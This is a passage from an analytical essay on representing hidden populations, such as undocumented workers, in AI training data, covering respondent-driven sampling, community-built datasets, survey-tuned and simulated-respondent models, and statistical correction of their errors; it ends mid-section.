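Most of the other corrections work better the more a developer knows about who wrote each text. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) describes software that infers Twitter users' demographics from their profiles, then weights the users to make samples from Europe more representative. Inferring someone's age for this purpose is fairly harmless, but a developer who used the same approach to infer who is undocumented, sells sex or is secretly gay would produce a list of accounts belonging to people who have worked hard to avoid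 being recorded.

A hidden population is hidden partly because it has no sampling frame, or list of its members, and this would create one. A court could order the developer to hand over the list, or someone could steal it. A file made for one purpose can end up serving another, as happened when Medicaid data reached the Department of Homeland Security. An immigration officer could also visit someone whom the software wrongly labeled as undocumented. Deas and colleagues warn that adding more of a community's text without its consent can increase privacy risks, even when the aim is better representation.

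A developer could reduce the danger by labeling sources instead of people, or by calculating weights during training and never storing them. Giving more weight to a whole forum about living without immigration papers reveals less than giving it to 40 of the forum's members. But weighting the whole forum brings back the problem of not knowing who wrote the text, because the posts may come from immigrants, their lawyers, people pretending to be either, or officers monitoring the forum.

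## Collecting new text through the people concerned

A developer who wants text by undocumented cleaners could ask the cleaners for it, instead of guessing which forum posts are theirs. Researchers already reach such people through peer recruitment. *Conducting Respondent-Driven Sampling with Ethnic Minority Populations* (Leonard, 2025) reviews 39 studies that used respondent-driven sampling (RDS). In one of them, carried out in Houston in 2010, researchers started with three initial participants, called seeds, and surveyed 226 undocumented Central American women in four months. They paid each woman $20 for taking part and $5 for each woman she recruited.

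The Houston women answered a questionnaire about HIV, and their answers would be little use for training a model. The same coupons could perhaps bring in people willing to give longer accounts in their own words. No published corpus appears to have been built this way. The nearest precedent is *A qualitative analysis of psychosocial outcomes among women with sexual violence-related pregnancies*, a study in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Researchers there used coupons to recruit women for a survey, then invited every fifth woman who had ended her pregnancy, and every twentieth who was raising the child, to a longer interview.

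### How a project might work

Before handing out coupons, the organizers would need to find out whether undocumented cleaners know one another and what would scare them away. Of the 21 studies in Leonard's review that did this kind of groundwork, 16 needed few seeds for the size of their samples. The one study that reported skipping it, on migrant men in London who have sex with men, recruited 17 seeds and ended with 20 participants.

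The organizers would then pick seeds from several subgroups, such as women who clean offices at night, women who live in an employer's home, and recent arrivals who speak an indigenous language, because a chain that starts among office cleaners might never reach anyone else. The best seeds are people whom others already trust. *A peer-educator driven approach for sampling populations at increased mpox risk* describes a study that used peer educators as seeds. Each seed would get about three coupons. Leonard recommends sending the coupons by phone, partly because other people are less likely to find them. The message need not mention immigration.

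Most contributions would probably be spoken. In 2023, StammerTalk, an online community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, collected speech through one-hour video calls. The interviewers also stuttered, and half of each call was a conversation about the participant's life. *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* (Li and Wu, 2024) documents the project from its start. Similarly, an undocumented cleaner could talk in Spanish with an interviewer who has also lived without papers. She could describe the last time she was ill and what she did, or write about it if she preferred.

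She would also say how many other undocumented people she knows, which RDS needs to calculate its weights, and whether she ever posts in public. The questionnaire should be short because even a routine question can expose someone. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* that a gender label in a speech collection outs any speaker who is neither a man nor a woman.

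Staff would transcribe the recording, delete it, and remove names, streets, employers and dates from the transcript. They would keep the coupon numbers apart from the transcripts, since the two together would show who knows whom. *Govern With, Not For* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with people who had redacted recordings of stuttered speech by hand. The work was slow, and it is uncertain how well redaction protects speakers whose voices identify them. A transcript leaves out the voice, but a neighbor could still recognize the speaker from a story about a fever, a night shift and a cousin's lease.

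People from the group would then review the transcripts, since they might catch mistakes that outsiders miss. According to *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026), people who stutter have had limited power over how stuttered speech collections are made, and students who don't stutter labeled one German collection. Reviewers could also remove any code word that protects people only as long as outsiders don't know it. But a reviewer in Houston might recognize the woman who told the story, so it would be safer to use reviewers from another city.

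The organizers would wait a few months before using any contributions for training. During that time a contributor could withdraw by quoting the number on her coupon, without giving her name. Some would. De Souza Santos and Gama (2024), in *Hidden Populations in Software Engineering*, report that some participants in their studies of LGBTQ people in the software industry agreed to take part and later pulled out. A few months may not be long enough. A professor who helps run an archive of stuttered speech told Li and colleagues about a contributor who asked for removal years later. The professor deleted the recording, but removing it from a trained model would have been far harder.

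### What carries over from surveys

A text project would use RDS mainly for its reach. De Souza Santos and Gama found that referrals by peers were better than open calls at reaching people and keeping them, and some people agreed to an interview only after asking a friend about the researchers. Open calls tend to find people who are already less hidden. StammerTalk advertised on its public account, and 83.6% of the contributors whom Li and Wu surveyed had already had therapy, joined a support group or found some other help with stuttering. *TMASC* (Wong, 2026) describes a collection from 196 transmasculine people recruited through email and social media. The typical participant had told family, partner and friends about his gender history. RDS coupons might bring in someone who has told only two friends, but they can't reach an undocumented live-in cleaner who knows no other undocumented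 people.

This method gives people who contribute text less anonymity than it gives survey respondents. The staff don't need a contributor's name, but whoever gave her the coupon may know that she took part. In a survey this does little harm, because her answers are reported only as part of a percentage. If her account is published, however, the recruiter may recognize it.

The weights are the hardest part of RDS to apply to text. In the earlier example of ten immigrants, the six who trust clinics know 20 group members each and the four who distrust them know five each, so weighting raises the share who distrust clinics from 40% to 73%. Suppose the six give 8,000 words each, while the four are more guarded and give 2,000 each. Only 14% of the words then come from people who distrust clinics. Reaching 73% would require counting each of their words 16 times as much as one of the others'. Repeating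 their text 16 times may not achieve this, because repeated text often lost half its value after four or five passes in Chai and Xiong's experiments.

Weighting can correct a survey percentage, but even the right weights can't supply missing text. One woman's "no" on a questionnaire can stand for the "no" of three women like her, because the answers are identical. Repeating her account of how a receptionist treated her doesn't add what happened to them or the words they would have used. The weights would be more useful as a guide to further collection. If they showed that people with few contacts were scarce in the sample, the organizers could look for more of them. Recruiting this way would complicate a survey estimate, but it would only make a corpus more varied.

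### Ten million words

If 2,000 people each gave 5,000 words, they would produce 10 million words, or about 13 million tokens. That is roughly one part in a million of a ten-trillion-token pretraining corpus. Pretraining minimizes the average loss, and adapting to so little text would barely reduce it.

Paying the contributors would be fairly cheap. According to STAMMA's *Company seeks stammering samples to train AI*, people who stammer could earn £35 for a one-hour session recording English speech. At that rate, paying 2,000 people for one session each would cost £70,000, though interviewers, transcription and review would probably cost more.

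Finding 2,000 people is harder. When each person gets three coupons, each wave is larger than the last only if more than a third of the coupons come back. If half came back, ten seeds would lead to 2,000 people in about 12 waves, but if only three in ten did, the chains would die out after about 100 people. Some chains die early in any case. In *Gender difference in early initiation of methamphetamine use among current methamphetamine users*, a study in Myanmar, three of the eight chains stopped at the second or third wave.

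Only three of the studies in Leonard's review recruited more than 1,000 people. *The prevalence and impact of childhood sexual abuse on HIV-risk behaviors* describes a larger project in India that aimed to recruit 1,000 men who have sex with men at each of 12 sites. A project collecting text from 2,000 people would therefore probably have to cover several cities.

It would also require more of people than a survey does. *Respondent-driven sampling as Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Goel and Salganik, 2009) cites studies in Brazil, Ukraine and Estonia in which some men stayed away because they didn't want the HIV test that came with the interview. A request for a recording may also put people off. In Wong's collection, 196 people completed the questionnaire but only 66 also recorded their voices. At that rate, 2,000 contributions would take about 6,000 participants, more than half of a hidden population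 of 10,000.

### Where a little text goes further

The 13 million tokens would be a much larger share of the text used in later tuning, more than a tenth if a developer tuned a model on 100 million tokens. Even a small collection can help at this stage. Gong, Xue and colleagues (2024) found in *AS-70* that speech recognition systems such as Whisper became significantly better at transcribing stuttered Mandarin after tuning on StammerTalk's recordings, about an hour from each of 70 people. Training on text from SLAyiNG similarly improved the prediction of queer slang.

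Both results concern how words sound or which words people use. A model can probably learn a good deal about stuttering from a few dozen speakers. But undocumented people's knowledge of clinics differs from city to city and can change within a month, so a model tuned on their accounts might learn how they talk sooner than what they know.

Retrieval suits that kind of knowledge better. A retrieval system finds passages related to a user's question and gives both to the model, so it doesn't matter that a passage is a tiny share of all text. One cleaner's account of a clinic could help the next cleaner who asks. Staff could correct it if the clinic began asking for papers, and delete it if she withdrew. However, retrieval can show her words almost unchanged to anyone who asks, including an immigration officer. An open chatbot could safely use general advice from such accounts, but clinic names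 might belong in a members-only service.

Testing a model takes the least text and exposes contributors the least, because test questions don't have to include anyone's story. *Amplify Initiative* (2025) describes a pilot in sub-Saharan Africa that trained 259 experts in fields such as health and education. The experts produced 8,091 annotated queries in seven languages, which developers can use to test models, and 155 of them are co-authors of the collection. An organization representing a hidden population could test a model with its own questions, keep them private and publish only the score.

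The RDS weights would also work here, because a score can be a percentage. If 500 cleaners each judged a model's advice about a fever, weighting could correct the percentage who found it sound, though design effects would leave wide margins of error.

### Collections that communities have built

Tattle, a civic technology organization in India, works with people who have faced online abuse, or who work with those who have, to build datasets for detecting it. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) followed its work for eight months for *Can Data Work be Reparative?*. One project is a list of more than 650 abusive terms in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. The contributors changed how Tattle sorted the terms by pointing out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as a profession. A developer who had only downloaded the words would probably have missed this.

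In another project, Tattle paid 23 social workers, journalists, psychologists and others to write 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing the safety of language models. They received 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, around ten times the usual rate in India, and Tattle later shared out what was left of the budget. If all 23 had attended all six workshops, the payments would have come to about $4,200, or $2 a prompt. Tattle still learned that its bid had looked expensive, and it doubted anyone would fund larger collections made this way.

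Controlling how the finished collection is used is a separate problem. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, worked with three organizations for people with dwarfism or impaired vision, each of which had assembled 400 photographs for training and testing image generators. Each organization wrote its own license by starting from one of two standard Creative Commons licenses and adding clauses on matters such as permitted uses and respectful representation. The worksheet they used included a ban on surveillance as an option. The organizations still worried about enforcement, with good reason, since a small charity cannot inspect a commercial model's training data.

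| Collection | Size | Who controls its use |
|---|---|---|
| StammerTalk | Speech from 70 people | A volunteer core team, with technical partners |
| TMASC | 196 questionnaires, 66 recordings | The researcher; users register and get a password |
| SLAyiNG | 3,405 public examples and 121 riskier ones | The researchers; they release the 121 only on request |
| Tattle's list of slurs | More than 650 terms | Tattle, which has not settled the terms for technology companies |
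| Disability photographs | Three sets of 400 | Each organization, through its own license |

*From Li and Wu, Wong, Veloso and colleagues, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues and Choksi and colleagues.*

Other projects have tried to build protection or payment into the collection process. *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech collection, relied on local coordinators and adopted safeguards against voice cloning. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) proposes charging for licenses and using the revenue to expand the collection, to the benefit of the community that made it. Its first collection is isiXhosa speech.

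Contributors seem to care more about control than about money. Li and colleagues surveyed 149 people who stutter in China and the United States. On a five-point scale of importance, easy deletion, regular updates, vetting of data users and an open channel for questions all averaged between 4.0 and 4.4. Payment was the least important of four possible influences on their willingness to share data. Small organizations struggle to provide this control. One organizer told Li and colleagues that he took most of his release form from ChatGPT because the project was running out of time. When he filled it out, he had not considered that a technology company might also want the recordings.

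Few contributors want to run a collection themselves. Most of Tattle's contributors left licensing decisions to Tattle, and only one pressed for more independence from the technology industry. In a hidden population, nobody can consult contributors about a new use of their text if nobody knows how to reach them. A committee of openly known members of the population could decide for them, but those members would be the people with the least to hide. Sheppard and colleagues ask organizers to state openly whom a project leaves out. They note that Queer in AI, a network of researchers from which such a project might recruit, consists mostly of English speakers from richer countries.

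### Pretenders, pressure and consent

Any project that pays members of a group will attract people who don't belong to it. Goel and Salganik note that people who don't inject drugs commonly try to join studies of those who do, for the money. *Using respondent-driven sampling (RDS) to recruit illegal poly-substance users in Cape Town* describes a study that screened for such people by testing participants' urine for drugs. The Indian project printed a hologram on its coupons to make them harder to copy. In St. Petersburg, researchers measured participants' forearms and wrists to recognize anyone who came back for a second payment, according to *Comparing sexual risks and patterns of alcohol and drug use*.

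The hologram and the measurements would work for a text project, but no equivalent of the urine test could show that someone is undocumented. Asking for documents would frighten off the people the project wants. An interviewer from the group could ask about things that outsiders rarely know, such as how a cleaner without papers gets paid, and would probably catch most pretenders. Reading the text afterwards is a much weaker check, since the volunteers who labeled queer slang barely agreed on which authors belonged to the group.

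People who only pretend to belong to the population can also distort a corpus more than a survey. If 5% of survey participants are pretending, they can shift a percentage by about five points at most. If 5% of the contributors to a corpus are pretending, and each supplies five times as many words as a real member, they write 21% of the text. A fixed payment and a limit on length would help.

Chatbots make this worse, because an impostor can use one to write 5,000 plausible words in a minute. The model would then be trained on a chatbot's imitation of an undocumented cleaner, labeled as first-person text. Bots could also redeem coupons sent by phone much faster than anyone could use paper ones. Leonard's evidence in favor of phone coupons offers little reassurance, since the latest studies she found were conducted in 2019. Meeting people in person is a stronger check, but it requires frightened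 people to turn up somewhere.

Paying participants to recruit friends can put pressure on the people they ask. A cleaner may find it hard to refuse a sister who needs the $5, and harder to refuse a supervisor. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Goel and Salganik cite a study of people who inject drugs in Chicago in which some participants tended to recruit those closest to them, and the payments strengthened this tendency. But Leonard cites a study of young Black adults in rural Georgia which found that participants cared more about getting their friends paid than about their own bonus.

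One safeguard is to pay both the recruiter and the recruit for the visit, whether or not the recruit contributes any text. A woman pressured by her sister to take part could then come in, say privately that she would rather not talk, and leave with the money without her sister finding out. The same rule also helps pretenders, who would no longer have to invent a story. The organizers would have to weigh the two problems, but pressure is probably the more serious one for people who risk deportation.

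In respondent-driven sampling (RDS), participants recruit other participants, so the first explanation of a study can come from a friend. After the RDS survey of household heads in Uganda, researchers asked villagers how they had understood it. In *Community understanding of Respondent-Driven Sampling in a medical research setting in Uganda*, McCreesh, Tarsh and colleagues (2013) concluded that this form of recruitment may make informed consent harder to obtain. They also warned of bias when researchers and villagers understand key concepts differently.

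Those men had agreed to a survey, which is fairly familiar. A cleaner in Houston might come because her sister told her that a nice woman pays people to talk about doctors. The interviewer would have to explain that a company may train a model on her words, that strangers will use the model, and that after a certain date nobody can easily take her words out. Before recording anything, the interviewer could ask her to explain this in her own words. If she couldn't, the interviewer could pay her anyway and send her home without recording her.

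## Survey-tuned models and simulated respondents

Recording the stories of 2,000 frightened people is slow and burdens them. Two other corrections need little or no new text from people. A developer can tune a model on existing survey answers, or have the model write answers or whole documents as a member of a particular group would. A model that answers surveys this way is a simulated respondent, and researchers often call the practice silicon sampling.

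### Tuning on survey answers

Ordinary text seldom shows who wrote it and never shows how many people like the author agree, but survey data contain both. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a training collection called SubPOP from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American research organization. Each of its roughly 70,000 examples contains a question with its answer options, a group such as people living in the South, and the share of that group who chose each option.

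During tuning, the model reads the question and the group and gives a probability to each option. Training then reduces the gap between these probabilities and the survey's percentages:

loss = Σ p × log₂(p ÷ m)

Here p is the share of the group who chose an option, m is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the options. If 38% of a group trust clinics and the model gives trust a probability of 70%, the loss is 0.31 bits. The loss is zero when the model also gives 38%.

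Suh and colleagues tested their models on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They measured the distance between a model's answers and people's answers by how much probability would have to move between answer options, and how far. For the largest model, this distance fell from 0.160 with the best prompt to 0.096 after tuning. Two samples of real people differed by 0.033, and treating all options as equally likely gave 0.208. Across models and tests, tuning cut the distance by 32% to 46%, and it also helped with groups left out of training.

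The gains don't extend to every kind of question. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that models tuned on countries' answers did worse on new questions than on new countries. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tuned models on SubPOP and used them to simulate what people had eaten the day before. The resulting estimate of average calorie intake was off by 181%, about twice the error of models without that tuning.

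The larger problem for a hidden population is that few of its members probably answered the surveys. Suh and colleagues could only test groups whose members had taken part in polls, because they compared the model's percentages with the poll results. An undocumented cleaner who avoids forms is unlikely to have joined a polling panel, and if she did, she probably didn't state her immigration status.

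### Prompting a model to answer as someone else

Simulating a respondent requires no training. A researcher writes a short description of a person, adds a question and its options, and prompts the model to answer. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions, usually based on real survey participants, gives a simulated sample.

Researchers can turn a model's output into a survey answer in several ways. They can read the probabilities of the first token, restrict the model to the permitted answers, let it write freely and classify the result, or have it state a percentage for every option. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such methods using 32 million simulated answers to American and German political surveys. Stated percentages came closest to the answers of real groups, and having the model reason at length did not consistently help.

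The methods also differed in stability. Ahnert and colleagues reversed or relabeled the options and compared the largest models' answers with their earlier ones. With first-token probabilities, agreement was only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Restricting the models to the permitted answers raised this to 0.74. Some of what looks like a group's opinion may therefore come from how researchers collected the answers.

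A developer could use the same kind of prompt to generate 10,000 forum posts in the voice of undocumented cleaners with fevers and add them to a training corpus. Simulated survey answers are easier to check than simulated posts because researchers can compare them with real people's answers to the same survey.

### The right average for the wrong groups

*Population Fidelity*, which appeared in September 2026, describes one such check. The researchers took answers from five countries in the World Values Survey, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They sorted the respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and had models answer for each group. They measured the distance between two sets of answers as

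d = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ| ÷ (K − 1)

K is the number of ordered options, and Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of the two groups who chose option k or a lower one, with k running from 1 to K − 1. For a yes-or-no question, d is simply the difference between the shares who said yes. Three scores use this distance:

accuracy = 1 − average d between the model's and the survey's answers for each group

adaptability = the smaller of A and 1/A, where A = median d between pairs of groups in the model ÷ median d between the same pairs in the survey

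structure = ρ, or 0 if ρ is negative, where ρ is the rank correlation between the model's and the survey's distances for all pairs of groups

Adaptability measures whether a model's groups differ from one another as much as real groups do, and structure measures whether the differences are between the right groups. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

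In the invented example below, the survey and both models put average trust in clinics at 63%, counting the three groups equally.

| | Survey | Model that gives everyone the average | Model that mixes up the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens who trust clinics | 80% | 63% | 70% |
| Green card holders who trust clinics | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Undocumented people who trust clinics | 40% | 63% | 80% |
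| Accuracy | | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Adaptability | | 0 | 1 |
| Structure | | undefined | 0 |

Real models had similar faults. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and answering method, median accuracy was 0.83 but median structure was only 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 combinations. Giving every group the survey's overall average would have been at least as accurate in 157 of the 164. More variety did not fix the problem. Nine of the 52 combinations from untuned models exaggerated the differences between groups, and ρ was above 0.1 in only one of those nine.

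The researchers then tuned six models toward Germany and Mexico with CultureLLM, a method that paraphrases questions from the World Values Survey and pairs each with an answer based on the country's overall results. Mexican tuning brought the models' average answers closer to the Mexican average, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the overall score within Mexico fell by 0.010, because the models' groups became more alike (median adaptability fell from 0.62 to 0.42) and structure hardly changed. German tuning lowered the overall score within Germany by 0.021 on average, although one model's score on happiness rose by 0.371.

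This is unsurprising, since paraphrases of a national result contain nothing about how people within the country differ. Tuning on each group's own answers, as SubPOP does, could in principle teach a model those differences. *Population Fidelity* tried this and found that structure was still the weakest score, but it tested only one small model.

A national average can conceal how much a small group differs from everyone else. If 3% of a country's adults are undocumented, and 38% of them trust clinics compared with 80% of everyone else, the national figure is 78.7%. A model tuned to give that figure for everybody would be about 1 point off for most people and 41 points off for undocumented adults. If the survey had missed them altogether, the national figure would be 80%, a difference nobody would notice. The scores in *Population Fidelity* would not reveal the error either, because the study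 did not sort people by immigration status.

### What a country's name adds

In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) tested which details about a respondent make a model's simulated answers more accurate. Two small models answered 42 questions from the European Social Survey in the role of 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. When the prompt gave only gender, age and birth year, the better model's country averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the name of the country raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding further details, including citizenship, country of birth and membership of a group that faces discrimination, brought no consistent gain.

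Within a country, the simulated answers barely correlated with those of the people described. The median correlation was at most 0.028, while a simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. Averaging the real results of neighboring countries, without any language model, ranked countries about as well as the model did and gave estimates much closer to their actual levels. Wang concludes that the model's answers reflect an assumption about the country that details about the respondent don't change. A model used this way would probably give much the same answers for the cleaner in Houston as for any American.

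The model might also get the direction wrong. It ranked the countries almost backwards, with a correlation of −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Higher numbers on that question's answer scale mean less agreement, but the prompt gave only the range of numbers, not their meaning. Wang repeated ten questions of this kind with the ends of the scale named in words, and adding the country then improved the model's answers to eight of them. Wang could find the mistake because real Europeans had answered the same questions. A developer simulating a hidden population that has not been surveyed might never notice it.

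Larger studies have also found sizable errors. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's "digital twins", simulated stand-ins for survey respondents, estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) gives an average error of about 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. Pew's companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, finds that simulated respondents also tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

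Simulated respondents match real polls better on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns's simulated respondents came within about 2 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and on voting for Congress, but were as much as 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. They published their tests through a survey firm, which has a commercial interest in real respondents, but the pattern makes sense if a model does best where its training text contains many poll results. Accuracy also varied by topic in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), where one method's errors in average opinion were about twice as large for immigration (0.60 standard deviations) as for moral questions (0.31).

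### A hurricane survey in Florida

*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (Wang, Guo and McCarty, 2026) tested whether a model could identify the groups a survey under-represents, a task close to identifying the people missing from its own training data. The test used a survey of 946 Florida residents after Hurricane Milton in 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked eight groups by how likely a survey after a hurricane was to under-represent them. The rank correlation between its ranking and the real gaps between the sample and census figures was 0.12.

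The model correctly ranked Hispanic people among the most under-represented groups. But it ranked Black people first, although their share of the sample was within a percentage point of their share of the population, and it ranked people with high incomes last, although they were the second most under-represented group. A correlation across eight groups is imprecise, so this is weak evidence about models in general. The model probably made these errors because the prompt told it to rely on published research about disasters, while the sample came from an online panel with its own peculiarities. A model asked who is missing from a corpus might similarly list groups that researchers have already written about.

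A test using the same survey was more encouraging. The researchers hid all the answers about hurricane preparation given by people with at least two of four disadvantages, such as low income or poor health, and had the model fill them in. When the model used only each person's background, its typical error was 1.68 points on a five-point scale. With real answers from five similar people and other statistics from the survey, the error fell to 1.44, slightly better than the 1.50 of the best conventional method. The test involved only 72 disadvantaged people, and the model could draw on answers from many others like them, so the result doesn't show how well simulation would work for a group entirely absent from the data.

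Another test in the study showed that an overall average can hide errors within groups. One method's average error was zero only because it overestimated better-off people's answers by 0.34 points and underestimated disadvantaged people's by 0.41.

### Where simulation works

Models predict survey answers best when they have a lot of real information about the people or the kind of question. Hou and Wang describe a study by Park and colleagues of 1,052 American adults. A model given only demographic facts correctly predicted 60.4% of a person's answers to survey questions. When it was also given an interview and other survey answers from the same person, it predicted 72.8%, not far below the 79.5% of their own answers that people repeated when asked again.

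In a study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, though it tended to overstate their size. In a separate set of very large experiments, the correlation was only 0.39. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a project that tuned two models on about 2.9 million answers from more than 400,000 participants. Their errors on new experiments were 26% and 30% lower than GPT-4o's.

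A simulation can therefore help a researcher choose which version of a question to try first, or fill a gap in a survey that similar people have answered. Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues (2025) reviewed 189 papers in *More Parameters Than Populations* and found that few studies test models systematically across several populations, languages or topics, so it is uncertain how far such successes extend. Park's approach would require a long interview with the cleaner in Houston, and a developer who had that interview could use the cleaner's own words instead of a simulation.

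### The circularity argument

A model's output depends on its training data, its prompt and chance. If nobody in a group has written anything, and the prompt contains none of their answers, the model must rely on other people's text to answer in their name. The result will often resemble an outsider's imitation.

In the group of 10,000 people who fear records, 2,000 write publicly, and 70% of those 2,000 trust clinics. A model trained on their writing might generate answers for the 8,000 who write nothing, and about 70% of those answers would also express trust. The corpus would seem to cover everybody, but it would put trust in clinics at about 70% instead of the true 38%. The next model trained on these answers would learn the same error.

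Generating more answers does not help. Hou and Wang express the expected squared error of a simulated average as

squared error = variance ÷ number of answers + bias²

More simulated answers shrink only the first part of the error. If the true share is 45% and the model's is 50%, a 95% interval based on 100 simulated answers contains the truth 81% of the time, but one based on 1,000 contains it only 11% of the time. Meng's warning about large datasets applies here too, and simulated answers are much cheaper to produce in bulk than real ones.

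A model can do more than repeat what the writers said, and the argument goes too far if it implies otherwise. A model may have learned that clinics keep records and that people without papers fear records, and it could infer that many of them distrust clinics even if none of them ever wrote so. Published figures such as KFF's would support the inference. But sensible reasoning could put the share at 20%, 40% or 60%, and nothing in the model's training text shows which is right. Hou and Wang make the same point formally. Two populations can have the same mix of ages, jobs and other traits but different opinions, and a model given only the mix would produce the same answers for both.

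### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Only real answers can settle the matter, but a small number may be enough. Statisticians call this kind of correction rectification, and the best-known version is prediction-powered inference. A researcher simulates an answer for everyone in the population, surveys a small sample of them, and uses the sample to measure how wrong the simulation was:

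corrected estimate = λ × average simulated answer for everyone + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer) for the people surveyed

The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on the simulation. Suppose λ is 1 and the model predicts that 70% of the 10,000 people trust clinics. A researcher surveys a random 100 of the 10,000 and finds that 38 trust clinics, while the model had predicted that 70 of those 100 would. The model overestimated trust in this sample by 32 percentage points, so subtracting 32 points from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 38%.

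Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, using 100 real answers per question. Four ways of simulating answers had average errors of 35% to 86% of the true value. After correction, with λ chosen to suit the data, the errors fell to between 3% and 5%.

Most of that improvement came from the real answers. In the example, the 100 people surveyed would have produced an estimate of 38% without any simulation. Simulated answers add precision only if they tend to be right about which people trust clinics, and in the experiments by Krsteski and colleagues they added little. At best, adding them made 100 real answers as precise as 114, and the averages for the four methods ranged from 101 to 107. When the researchers fixed λ at 1, the simulated answers made the estimates less precise than the real answers alone.

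In a more favorable example from Hou and Wang, 100 real answers are worth 148 when the characteristics of 900 other people are known and the correlation between simulated and real answers is 0.6. With the correlation of 0.028 from the European study, the same formula gives a gain of less than one answer. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) shows that the precision of the result depends on how hard the model's errors are to correct, not on its accuracy. An inaccurate model can still be useful if its errors are the same for everybody, because those are easy to subtract.

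Researchers can also use their real answers to tune the model. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) recommends dividing the answers between tuning and correction, because each additional answer used for either purpose helps less than the one before. Krsteski and colleagues found that most of the answers should go to correction.

### The sample that the correction needs

If the 100 people surveyed all came from the 2,000 who write publicly, about 70 of them would trust clinics. The model had simulated trust for 70, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 70%. The estimate would also seem more reliable, because real people had apparently confirmed it.

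Hou and Wang's proof that rectification removes bias requires everyone in the population to have a known, nonzero chance of being in the real sample. Rectification therefore fails, as weighting does, for people who have no chance of being included. Without such a sample, a researcher has to assume that answers are missing at random, an assumption that is unlikely to hold for people who avoid being recorded.

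Respondent-driven sampling could provide the real answers, but it's imprecise. With 500 participants and a design effect of 5.9, an estimate of 38% has a margin of error of about 10.3 points. Adding simulated answers would shrink that margin only to about 9.7 points, even if they helped as much as in the best case Krsteski and colleagues found. And if the most fearful people throw away their recruitment coupons, the correction will be biased in the same direction as the sample.

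The formula also requires simulated answers for the whole population, or for a large random sample of it, so researchers must know the characteristics of the people in it. Krsteski and colleagues note that researchers can usually get this information from a source such as a census, but no census lists undocumented cleaners by age, job and housing. A respondent-driven survey could record these characteristics, but its participants would already have answered the question about clinics, leaving no additional people for whom a simulated answer could help.

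Even a perfect correction to the percentage of simulated posts that express a view doesn't correct what the posts say. A developer who knew that 38% of the group trust clinics could discard simulated posts until 38% of the remaining ones expressed trust. The distrustful posts would still give reasons that the model had assembled from the writing of people outside the group. Publishing the 38% figure with an explanation of how researchers obtained it would be simpler, and models could learn it as they learn other survey results.

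## Consent, exposure and corrections that need no new records

Most of the corrections so far put more text by members of a hidden population into a model's training data. The argument for doing this rests on five premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. The gap in the text harms the group.
2. Adding text by members reduces the harm.
3. The benefit goes to the group.
4. Inclusion does not expose members.
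5. Members agree to it.

### Harm and repair

The claim that missing data causes harm is fairly well supported. Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, argues that regulators should treat missing data as a harm as important as bias, and mentions new immigrants and survivors of domestic violence who use aliases. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, reports that models often fail on reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they reliably solve in standard English.

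But missing data can also protect people. A model trained on nothing about how undocumented cleaners find work can't explain it to an immigration officer. This protection is limited because chatbots still answer when they lack data, unlike the systems Tucker is mainly concerned with, which return no result when they lack data on someone. If a cleaner asks a chatbot about her fever, it will give her bad advice based on what reporters and officials have written, and the officer can still use it to get everything the police have published.

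Adding text written by members of the group probably helps most with language and local facts. Training on queer slang made a small model better at predicting it, and an accurate post about a clinic's policy is useful even if its author is not typical of the group. The case for adding text is weaker for opinions, because the people willing to contribute are likely to be the least afraid, so more text from them would not correct the estimate of the group's trust in clinics. A supporter of inclusion could reply that the cleaner wants to know whether one clinic will ask for her papers, not what percentage of the group trusts clinics.

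### A health worker and a censor

If the new text improves a model, outsiders can use the improvement too. In a country where sex between men is a crime, for example, gay men might post in public but call HIV medicine "vitamins" and the police "the in-laws". A nurse there gets a message from a patient who left his vitamins behind when the in-laws came. With a model that can interpret the code, she could learn that he has probably stopped his treatment and may be in hiding.

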